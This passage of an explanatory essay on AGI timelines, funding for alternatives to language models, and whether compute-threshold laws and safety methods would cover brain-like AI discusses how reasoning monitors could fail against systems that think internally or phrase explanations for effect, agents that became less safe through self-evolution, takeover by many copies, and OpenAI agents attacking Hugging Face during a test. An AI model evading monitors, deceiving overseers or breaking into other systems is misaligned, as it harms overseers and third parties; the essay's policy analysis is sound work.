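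A few months also seems optimistic because researchers might struggle to get funding. Companies have raised enormous sums on the expectation that language models will keep improving. If the models stopped improving, investors might cut funding just when researchers needed it for untested ideas. But a proposal with impressive early results could attract that money quickly. Alexander's account is plausible if such a proposal already exists when scaling stalls, but much less plausible if researchers still have to invent one.

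### If language models fail, should forecasts lengthen?

The success of language models is the main reason many people expect AGI soon. If these models are a dead end, those people have lost most of their evidence and should move their forecasts later. In *My AI Opinions*, for example, Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He bases the early dates largely on METR's time horizons and similar trends in language models.

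How much the failure of scaling lowers a forecaster's estimate of the chance of AGI depends on what they expect from other methods. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that language models can lead to AGI and, if they can, an 80% chance that they will do so within ten years. If they can't, the forecaster gives another method a 20% chance in the same period. The overall chance of AGI within ten years is then 56% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20%), and it falls to 20% if the forecaster learns that scaling has failed.

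The first two numbers are invented, but the 20% is a commenter's estimate of the chance of AGI within a decade if present progress fizzles. The commenter took Byrnes's worries seriously. Alexander's formula gives a 53% chance of another transformer-sized advance over ten years. The two figures are compatible if such an advance has a little under a 40% chance of being enough to produce AGI. Failure should lengthen forecasts, as the objection says, but a one-in-five chance within a decade is still too high to ignore.

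People who never based their forecasts on language models have less to revise. Byrnes has long expected these models to plateau, and says the next method will take "probably 5 to 25 years" to arrive. He doesn't rule out 2030, because it took only five years to get from the first GPT model in 2018 to GPT-4, and deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. He also doubts that anyone can confidently rule out a wait until 2050. His range is narrower than Alexander's formula implies. That formula gives another advance like the transformer a 36% chance of arriving within five years, a 38% chance of taking between five and 25, and a 26% chance of taking longer.

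Other skeptics have given similar ranges or declined to give one. At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted a new paradigm of AI architectures within three to five years. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told Dwarkesh Patel that a system that could learn as people do and then become superhuman was five to 20 years away. *A Bear Case* expects none of the known ways of improving AI to lead to AGI, but its author says he doesn't know the timings. In 2023, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* considered whether a plateau would put transformative AI many decades away. Its author was fairly confident that transformative AI wouldn't arrive in 2023, less confident about 2024, and increasingly uncertain about anything much later.

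These forecasts are mostly personal judgment, and some come from people whose companies depend on a new method arriving. Demski, for example, says his median for superintelligence is decades away after he talks with Tsvi, but only years away after he talks with Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of short timelines.

Stuart Russell often uses an example from physics to warn that breakthroughs are hard to predict. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine." The next day, after reading a report of the speech, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a field's best-informed people may have no warning of a conceptual advance, though most experts who say that something is far off are not refuted so quickly.

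### Who is paying for alternatives?

Investors have begun to put large sums into other methods. LeCun left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion. The company says it is building systems that understand the physical world, remember, plan and remain controllable, which is the program LeCun set out in 2022.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build a system that learns from its own experience instead of human data. The company announced $1.1 billion in funding in April 2026. Flapping Airplanes, a lab devoted to training AI on far less data, announced $180 million in January 2026.

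Sutskever said in November 2025 that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion. Its stated sole goal and product is a safe superintelligence, but it has published little about its method. Sutskever argues that the field is returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, partly because models generalize much worse than people do. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded Ndea in January 2025 to work on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains a few examples. They plan to use deep learning to guide the search.

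The four published figures add up to more than $5 billion. That is small compared with what the largest technology companies spend on data centers, but enough for serious experiments. The sum also weakens the claim that language models have crowded out all other approaches, which was part of Chollet's complaint about OpenAI.

Investment in these groups doesn't show that any of them is close to a working method. AMI Labs' investors valued it at about $4.5 billion, including the money it had just raised. If they thought it had a 0.5% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion, that chance alone would be worth $5 billion, so they could pay that price even if they expected the company to fail. Japan's government also spent about $400 million between 1982 and 1992 on its Fifth Generation project, an unsuccessful attempt to transform AI with computers built for logical reasoning.

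Funding does show that people are looking for other methods in several directions. The Lindy calculation doesn't account for this effort. If more researchers work on alternatives now than in the years after 2017, the next advance may come sooner than the transformer's age suggests, unless the remaining ideas are much harder to find.

### What could people do with more time?

If the new method takes 20 years to arrive, alignment researchers have longer to work on problems such as designing the drives of a brain-like system, and governments have time to hire experts and negotiate agreements. People could also strengthen defenses that would help against any powerful AI, for example by securing critical software and screening orders for dangerous DNA.

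Byrnes, who expects a sudden takeoff, would much rather AGI came later because he thinks the technical work is nowhere near ready. Alexander estimates that p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with an excellent alignment team that has years to work and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre team rushed by its company. That comparison involves more than time, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of a delay alone.

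Russell makes the best-known case for using that time early. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he asks whether people who detected a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069 would call it too soon to worry. He argues that the right time to start depends on both how long the solution will take and when the danger will arrive. If preparation takes 30 years and the danger is 25 years away, people are already late. Byrnes adds that people routinely plan decades ahead for climate change, infrastructure and retirement.

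The asteroid analogy is imperfect because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and mass, but nobody knows the design of a future AI, so some early work will be wasted. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, once compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that people are already working hard to build AGI. He says a better comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

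Russell's reply gives a convincing reason to start work, but it doesn't settle what to work on. Broad defenses and competent institutions are fairly likely to remain useful because they don't depend on the AI's design. Alignment research is less certain to, since a technique that works on language models may be useless for their successor.

### Why a later arrival might be more dangerous

In "Planning for AGI and beyond," published in February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that AGI could be safer if it arrived sooner. He considered four combinations, in which AGI comes soon or late and the takeoff that follows is fast or slow. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds." If AGI came early, there would be fewer spare chips on which it could suddenly expand, and he thought coordination would be easier.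 A slow takeoff would let people learn about safety from real systems and adapt to them.

The argument for hurrying depends on the stock of chips staying small. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that this would undercut OpenAI's own safety strategy, because more chips would make a sudden expansion easier. Hurrying also gives up years of preparation that people would certainly have had, for a gentler takeoff that may not happen.

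Altman was writing about AGI built with the methods OpenAI was already using. The case for hurrying is even weaker for a different method, because companies have already bought the chips. If Byrnes is right that training would need only about ten chips, the world's stock passed the dangerous level long ago, and adding to it wouldn't make the takeoff much more sudden. The size of the stock would matter more if the method needed a large data center.

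If scaling stalled, the stock of chips could shrink, since companies would buy fewer and the old ones would wear out or become obsolete. But the period just after a stall might be the riskiest. Data centers would be plentiful and their owners would need customers, so a small group with a new idea could rent computing power cheaply. Similarly, after the telecommunications crash of 2001, unused fiber-optic cable became cheap, which helped later internet companies grow.

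Over a longer delay, falling prices would let more people try to build AGI. The commenter who gave AGI a 20% chance within a decade also expected the cost of a lifetime-sized training run to fall from $200,000 to about $30,000 by 2030. At that price, far more laboratories could attempt one, and a regulator would find it harder to know who was trying. A delay also gives rival governments time to build their own programs, though it gives them time to reach agreements too.

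The greatest danger of a delay may be complacency. If the boom ends in disappointment, people may conclude that those who warned about AI were fooled by the same hype as the investors, and funding for safety research could disappear along with other AI funding. AI has had such slumps before, notably after the market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s. Research on neural networks continued in relative obscurity, and few outsiders were paying attention when deep learning took off.

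People wouldn't necessarily become complacent during a quieter period, because language models would still be in use and accidents with them could keep the public interested. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before AI becomes impossible to stop, there will be a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks or the start of the Covid pandemic did. Such an event might lead to better preparation, but it would be a terrible thing to rely on, and governments might respond only to the system that failed.

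### When does a delay help?

Let R₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the new method arrived today. Suppose that each year of preparation multiplies the risk by a, which is below 1 if the preparation works, and that each year of cheaper chips and additional developers multiplies it by b, which is usually above 1. After D years, the risk on arrival is:

R₀ · (a · b)^D

A delay makes the arrival of a different method safer if preparation lowers the risk faster than wider access raises it. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk starts at 20% and wider access raises it by 3% of its current level each year. If preparation lowers it by 5% of its current level each year, a ten-year delay reduces the risk to about 16%. If people lose interest and preparation lowers it by only 1% a year, the same delay increases the risk to about 24%.

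Preparation probably matters more than chips here, because it is easier to control and a fast takeoff would leave little time to catch up. A delay is most useful if governments keep their expertise after the excitement fades and researchers study the kinds of system that might replace language models, rather than working only on language models' problems or quitting because those models disappointed them.

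The formula covers only the arrival of the new method. In the meantime, people will keep using existing AI, and a longer wait means more years in which it could cause accidents or help criminals. People will still have to manage those dangers even if a later AGI would be safer.

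## Would today's rules and safety tests cover a different kind of AI?

Legislators and safety researchers designed most of today's rules and tests with language models in mind. Several laws identify dangerous models by how much computation was used to train them, and a brain-like system might need so little that the strictest duties would never apply to it. Some of the best safety tests assume that a model reasons in words and stops learning before release.

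### How the laws pick out dangerous models

A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies to a model once its training computation passes a set number of FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets that number at 10^25 and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses a "systemic risk", so the developer has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) calls this an initial threshold, meant to capture the most advanced models. A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose such a risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

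California set its threshold ten times higher. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward that threshold. Every developer of a model above the threshold must report critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

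New York's RAISE Act originally covered some cheaper models too. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it included models distilled from a frontier model (smaller models that learn from a larger one's output) if the computing cost more than $5 million. In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, that drops this clause and adopts California's thresholds for computation and revenue.

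| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | 10^26 operations | Tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Not passed |

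The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on December 2, when Keith (2026) reported on the debate in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would also apply only above 10^26 operations. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it.

### Where a brain-sized training run would fall

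If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it does about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years. A training run of that size would use a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The table also gives a higher estimate of the brain's speed, Byrnes's much lower guess and, for comparison, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

| Training run | FLOP | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with California's and New York's 10^26 |
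|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for brain-like AGI | 2×10^22 | 1/500 | 1/5,000 |
| 30 years of a brain at 10^15 FLOP per second | 10^24 | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 30 years of a brain at 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^26 | 10 times | Equal |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 50 times | 5 times |

The EU also has a lower threshold, which Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance company, puts at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language. Developers who cross it have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and complying with copyright law. A 10^24 FLOP training run would cross this threshold if the resulting model could generate language, but Byrnes's run would not.

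Language models can fall below the main thresholds too. DeepSeek's V3 was close to the best models when it came out in December 2024, but training it took only about a third of the compute in the EU's threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token, times the number of training tokens. For V3, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3×10^24 FLOP.

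The thresholds would still work if the new method began as inefficiently as Greenblatt expects. A system that needed 1,000 times as much computation as a brain would take 10^27 FLOP to train, which is above every threshold in the table. Regulators would see these early versions and could lower the thresholds before versions that needed less computation arrived. The thresholds would probably also cover a hybrid built on a large language model, because California adds the computation used to modify a model to the computation used to produce it.

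A system that keeps learning after deployment is harder to classify. Suppose that 10,000 copies, each running at 10^15 FLOP per second, pool what they learn at work. If all that computation counted, a system that started at 10^24 FLOP would pass the EU's threshold in about ten days and California's in under four months. But an explanatory note in the EU act refers to computation that improves a model "prior to deployment", and California counts changes that "the developer applies", so learning on the job might not count under either law.

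### What else could apply to it?

The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 51* describes this power, which remains in the July 2026 text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The criteria include a model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and its number of users. A model that learns from little data could meet the first two criteria before it had many users.

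IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the act regulates models only once they are on the EU market, not while they are still in research or development. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to become superintelligent before anyone releases it. If he is right, the Commission would have no model on the market to designate before then.

California's law applies earlier, from the start of a training run, and the largest developers have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But these duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If OpenAI had a serious incident with a small brain-like model, the law would encourage but not require the company to report it. An unreleased system that needed little computation would therefore fall outside the main duties in both places. New York also exempts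 academic research at its accredited universities, where a new method could well begin.

California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027, a state agency must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

Rules about use don't depend on how a system works. The AI Act has special requirements for AI in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, although the EU has postponed most of them until December 2027 or later. Older laws on medical devices and aircraft apply to software whatever its design. These rules are well suited to preventing accidents with unreliable systems, but they do little about a system that isn't in use yet.

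Liability law also covers new designs. The duties in New York's act add to a company's other legal obligations, and the EU's revised product liability rules cover software sold from December 9, 2026. The prospect of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to prevent harms that no regulator foresaw. But a company can't pay more than it has, so a firm worth $50 million that risks causing $10 billion of damage could pay for at most half a percent of it. The small groups in Byrnes's scenario would have even less money to lose.

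### Which safety methods would survive a new design?

Tests of behavior carry over fairly well to other kinds of AI, because testers can give the same task to any system that can attempt it. These tests are less useful when the system keeps changing afterward. As *Foom & Doom 1* points out, an AI that learns continually might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later.

Researchers can already see small versions of this problem. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT presented SEAL, a language model that turns new information into its own study material and then updates its weights by training on it. It correctly answered 47% of questions about passages it had studied and could no longer see, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. But as it made more updates, it got worse at questions about earlier passages. The team didn't test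 whether a model could lose its safety training in the same way.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shuai Shao and colleagues studied agents that improve themselves by updating their weights, memories, tools or working methods. Some became less likely to refuse harmful requests after building up memories of their own work, although nobody had tried to make them less safe. The result shows that a safety test can go out of date even if the developer does no new training, though it doesn't show how a brain-like system would change, because these agents were language models.

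Developers could retest a system regularly, or turn off its learning before they release it. Turning it off would preserve the value of the original tests but lose much of what made the system useful. Retesting would have to be frequent. If the system learned 100 times as fast as a person, roughly the speed-up Byrnes assumes for training, it could learn as much in a month between tests as a person does in more than eight years.

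Monitoring written reasoning depends much more on the AI's design. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several laboratories called it a "fragile opportunity" in a 2025 paper. They wrote that a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row before producing the next token. On a hard enough problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a monitor can read them too. A design that does more of its thinking internally has less need to write anything down.

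OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that, for existing models, monitors that could read a model's reasoning were generally better at detecting bad behavior than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But even a modest change to the transformer raises doubts about this kind of monitoring. Developers are already experimenting with looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing a token. Rob Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours* notes that OpenAI claims to have evidence that looping didn't reduce monitorability much, and he wants Congress to ask what experiments the company ran.

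Brain-like AGI might produce no written reasoning. Its developers could ask it to explain a plan, but if it chose its words for their effect, they would need to check the explanation like any other action. They could also record the reward it expected from each plan, which would show which plans it valued highly but not necessarily why.

Interpretability research, the study of what a network is doing based on its internal activity, has better prospects of carrying over to a different kind of AI. Its tools are limited even on language models. When Anthropic researchers traced the steps behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers in 2025, they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But in 2024 Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues applied several techniques developed for transformers to language models with a different architecture, and most still worked.

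Those models had also learned from human text, so they probably had some of the same concepts. AlphaZero is a harder test because it never saw a human game. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from it that differed from those in human play, and in a 2025 paper they reported that four grandmasters had learned from examples of these concepts. This suggests that people can learn something from a network even if it wasn't trained on human examples. But chess has exact rules and a small board, and AlphaZero didn't change while the researchers studied it. If a system never stopped learning, researchers would have to keep updating their account of it.

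Limits on large data centers would probably do little to stop a small group from training such a system, if Byrnes is right about how much computation it needs. Ten H100s draw about seven kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens. The limits could still reduce the danger after training, because fewer chips would mean fewer copies of the system. Byrnes finds it much more plausible that AGI could take over and get by without people if there are already enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies.

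Ordinary security measures carry over best to a different kind of AI because developers can isolate a computer from the internet, limit a program's permissions and log its actions without knowing how the program works. These measures would still have to withstand a system that might be much more capable than any their designers had tested.

### Byrnes's two doubts about governance

Byrnes thinks that once people know how to build brain-like AGI, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. If so, knowing where every large data center is and what it is running would help governments only slightly. He calls a training run on about ten H100s "all-but-impossible to track or govern".

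This claim depends on Byrnes's very low estimate of the computation needed. If the first working version required a large cluster, as Greenblatt expects, governments might have only a few companies to watch for a year or more. They would then have to prevent the method from spreading as it became cheaper, which would be difficult but is something they could attempt. If Byrnes's estimate is right, no threshold would help much. Lowering the EU's threshold 500-fold would cover GPT-3, released in 2020, and many harmless models, and regulators would still struggle to find a group that didn't report itself.

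Byrnes also thinks campaigns against language models could help the researchers doing what he considers the most dangerous work, who experiment with small models and publish the results openly. These researchers can say that they don't like language models either, and present their replacement as the safer choice. They already describe their work in terms such as "controllability" and "robustness". Byrnes considers them sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince regulators too.

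He gives examples of how researchers describe their work, but no case in which a campaign brought them money or a legal exemption. Still, a campaign could plausibly do so. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. A company whose method doesn't need large data centers could use that as a selling point.

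Campaigners can avoid the problem by opposing an outcome instead of a technology. Crowell & Moring also describe bipartisan interest in a ban on superintelligence, which could apply to any design. Byrnes imagines campaigners replying that they warned about AI in general terms for decades and hardly anyone listened until they could point to language models. The difficulty is real, but a campaign can use language models as its example and still ask for rules that cover their successors.

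Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate the small experiments that discussing it is a waste of time. He mentions an earlier American attempt to restrict the export of an algorithm. The algorithm spread anyway, and courts found the restriction unconstitutional. He sees some value in liability rules and in assuring companies that they can cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

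### Would a different trigger work better?

The best argument for compute thresholds is that developers know early whether they will cross one, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, the AI Act relies on training taking considerable planning, so a company should know before training ends that its model will cross the threshold. Computation is also fairly easy for outsiders to check, and a high threshold spares most small companies the cost of complying.

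Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, but shouldn't rely on it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. The AI researcher Sara Hooker objected the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Her objection is stronger for a new paradigm, because the usual reason to expect more compute to make models more capable is scaling laws fitted to existing methods. But her objection doesn't rule out a provisional filter if governments keep revising the filter and have another way to reach the models it misses.

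A capability trigger would apply when a system can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit serious software flaws. It works for any design and is the principle behind the EU's law, which uses computation only as a presumption of capability. But someone has to run the test, and a small group might see no reason to test a system that seems unimpressive. Regulators could look for unusually efficient learning as well as dangerous skills. A system that learned a wide range of unfamiliar tasks from very little experience would deserve attention even if it did none of them especially well yet.

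Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that rules should apply to developers instead of individual models, for example once a company spends a certain amount on AI research. This would cover a large company's work on every design, including small experimental models. The FRONTIER Act adopts part of the idea. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Act's large tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, but only if they have also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product yet, could fall below the revenue threshold however much it spent. Most new companies working on alternatives to language models would probably fall below it too.

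Governments could also regulate particular activities. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan's rewrite would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would cover one route to a fast takeoff, but not the one Byrnes describes, in which a few people do the remaining research themselves.

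These triggers miss different systems, so a law could apply when any one of them is met. A large developer would report all its advanced research, a smaller one would report a system that passed a capability test, and rules on use would cover whatever reached hospitals and power grids. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made such a law harder for states to pass by barring them from adding obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports, while the November version would let state laws stand if they are more protective. A secretive group with ten chips could still evade all these rules, and governments would probably learn of its work only if someone involved told them.

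## Which skeptics support strict regulation, and on what grounds?

Skeptics of scaling disagree about how strictly governments should regulate AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that September. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue developers over serious harm. Gary Marcus and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while Yann LeCun opposed it. All three doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, so that doubt can't explain why they disagreed.

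### Marcus's record since 2023

In March 2023 Marcus signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling on AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. When a colleague asked whether the letter would create unjustified fears of imminent superintelligence, Marcus replied that he still considered language models an "off-ramp" from the path to human-level AI, but that companies had little control over the software they were connecting to the outside world, and that later technology might be even harder to control. A Google researcher asked him how AI ranked among the world's dangers, and he answered that car accidents kill fewer people than cancer, but nobody would drop seatbelt laws for that reason.

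On May 16, 2023, Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three reforms they would make if they were in charge for a day. According to *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*, Marcus first asked for a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs. He then asked for a "nimble monitoring agency" to follow products after release. Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* reports that the agency would be able to recall flawed systems.

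In his prepared statement, which Time reprinted as *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, Marcus called for independent scientists to examine systems before release. He also suggested an international research body for AI safety, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The following month, in his written *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), he added that companies should pay for random or periodic audits. Asked about teenagers, he said he didn't immediately see a way to guarantee that chatbots would be safe for them.

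Altman also asked the senators for regulation, including licenses for the most capable models. Marcus wanted regulation too, but worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*, a set of slides from 2023, he imagined a bleak future in which a few companies become more powerful than states and use badly designed rules to shut out competitors. In that future, people worried about "AI safety" can't agree on anything with those worried about "AI ethics", and Congress gives up.

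Marcus's 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, expanded these proposals into a longer program. In a passage quoted by The Deep View, Marcus warns that "unreliable and unsafe AI could lead to mass catastrophes" and mentions chaos in electrical grids and accidental war. But much of the book is about who pays for ordinary harm. Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, quotes his complaint that companies expect the public to absorb the costs of misinformation and deepfake crime "without them paying a nickel."

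The table combines the testimony, the slides and the book's eleven recommendations, which DataEthics.eu lists. The last column is partly inference, because Marcus often defends one measure on several grounds.

| Measure | Who would act | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review before wide release | A national AI agency, with independent scientists | Accidents and foreseeable misuse |
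| Monitoring and recall | The same agency | Faults that appear only in use |
| Audits that companies pay for | Auditors with government backing | Faults that companies miss or hide |
| Liability | Courts | Harm whose cost now falls on the public |
| Data rights and privacy | Legislatures and courts | Surveillance and concentrated power |
| Transparency | Legislatures and the agency | Hidden faults and unaccountable companies |
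| AI literacy | Schools and governments | Misplaced trust and deception |
| International governance | Governments acting together | Misuse across borders and future loss of control |
| Research into trustworthy AI | Public funders, possibly through a body like CERN | Unreliability, now and in later systems |

The incidents of 2026 exposed a gap in this program. Marcus's main safeguard is a review before widespread deployment, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the main model involved was not a product. Governments could close the gap by applying the comparison with drugs fully. A drug company needs the FDA's permission before testing a new drug on people, as well as before selling it. An AI agency with the same powers could have set conditions for OpenAI's test. Marcus's proposal fits the case of GPT-6.1 Astra better, because OpenAI shelved that model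 after the kind of check he wants. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself and could have ignored the results.

### How likely does Marcus think extinction is?

Marcus has never given extinction a high probability. In March 2023 he mentioned 1% in a tweet, then said that the number was a thought experiment and that nobody knew the real one, though "it's not 0%." He did not sign the May 30 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In June he told AFP that extinction scenarios weren't concrete enough to worry him much yet, according to CGTN. He also wondered why signatories who were building AGI worked on it if they believed it might kill everyone.

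In July 2025 he published a post called "Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically", and the main reason he gave was Elon Musk's conduct as the head of an AI company. The change was in his view of the people in charge, which fits his long-standing claim that power matters more than intelligence.

Nobody has a good method for producing these numbers. An expert quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling." Marcus's support for regulation depends little on the number. He was already asking for an FDA-style review when he thought extinction very unlikely, because most of the harms he wants to prevent are far less severe.

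### Russell's fear of losing control

Stuart Russell thinks present methods are inadequate, but he fears loss of control more than Marcus does. In 2025 he said the huge investments in scaling had always seemed to him "misplaced" (Landymore, *Tip the Scales*). He told Live Science that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive" (*Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*).

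Stuart Russell doesn't expect those limits to last. In his July 2023 Senate testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, he said he studies how people can forever keep power over entities that will eventually become more powerful than they are. He asked for a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people and a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine. He also wanted a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself, and a requirement to withdraw systems that break the rules.

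Russell and Vincent Conitzer chaired the chapter on ethics and safety in AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The chapter argues that people find it very hard to specify objectives correctly, so a machine more capable than its makers, whether or not it is a language model, will probably pursue something they didn't want, and they will be unable to stop it.

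The 2026 International AI Safety Report says today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. Russell can accept that because he is mainly concerned with later systems. But the kill switch he proposes would also apply to current ones. He named breaking into other computers as a reason to switch a system off, and three years later OpenAI's agents did this to another company.

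### Bender, Gebru and AI Now

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru want binding rules but reject talk of superintelligence. In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), they and two colleagues argued that a language model strings words together from patterns in its training text without understanding them, and that ever-larger models caused harms such as pollution and bias. The Future of Life Institute cited the paper in its letter to support a pause, but all four published a reply criticizing the letter.

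In that reply, they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They objected that the letter drew attention away from those people and companies by presenting AI as a powerful mind that might escape. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic media and stop exploiting workers.

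Gebru also objects to AGI on engineering grounds. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, she argued that engineers can test a system for safety only if they know what it is for. Nobody can list the conditions under which a machine meant to do everything should work, so nobody can test it properly. She would rather have developers build systems for defined tasks. Companies that followed this advice would stop trying to build AGI, a more drastic step than most people worried about superintelligence ask for.

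The AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the power of technology companies, published a framework called "Zero Trust AI Governance" with two other groups in August 2023. Under the framework, governments would vigorously enforce existing laws and adopt "bold, easily administrable, bright-line rules", including bans on uses such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. The burden of proof would also shift from the public to companies, which would have to show that their systems are not harmful. Russell wants a similar shift, but he is concerned about a different danger.

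Bender and Gebru think that warnings about extinction distract from present harm and may help companies by making their products seem important. The AAAI chapter replies that it is reasonable to doubt that companies gain from warnings that their technology could end humanity. It also points out that people worried about extinction and people focused on present harm have long campaigned together against autonomous weapons. The two groups compete for attention, but a legislator who wants transparency and independent testing can get support from both.

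### What researchers told the AAAI

The AAAI surveyed its community for the 2025 report and got 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, around a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. In the best-known finding, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. The question covered every current approach, not only language models. The survey predates the results of 2026, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

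Van der Weij notes that 77% of respondents would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that a private company develops, but 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the majority as people who either didn't support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. Some of the 70% might therefore welcome a halt if they believed it could be enforced.

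Of the respondents who answered questions on ethics and safety, 61% chose regulation as a key strategy, behind education (74%) and technical research (72%). Misinformation was the most common ethical concern, at 75%. But respondents could choose which topics to answer. Judging by the exact percentages in this chapter, about 160 people, or a third of the sample, probably answered these questions. People who care about safety were probably more likely to choose this topic.

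The published totals only partly show how these views overlap. If the same people answered all three questions, at least 46% both doubted scaling and opposed a halt (76 + 70 − 100), and at least 58% both doubted scaling and wanted public control of AGI (76 + 82 − 100).

The totals don't show whether skeptics are more or less cautious than other researchers. Out of every 100 respondents, 76 doubted scaling and 30 did not oppose a halt. If those 30 included all 24 respondents who didn't doubt scaling, only six would be skeptics, and skeptics would be far more opposed to a halt than their colleagues. If all 30 were skeptics, skeptics would be less opposed than their colleagues. Readers could tell only if the AAAI published how each person answered both questions.

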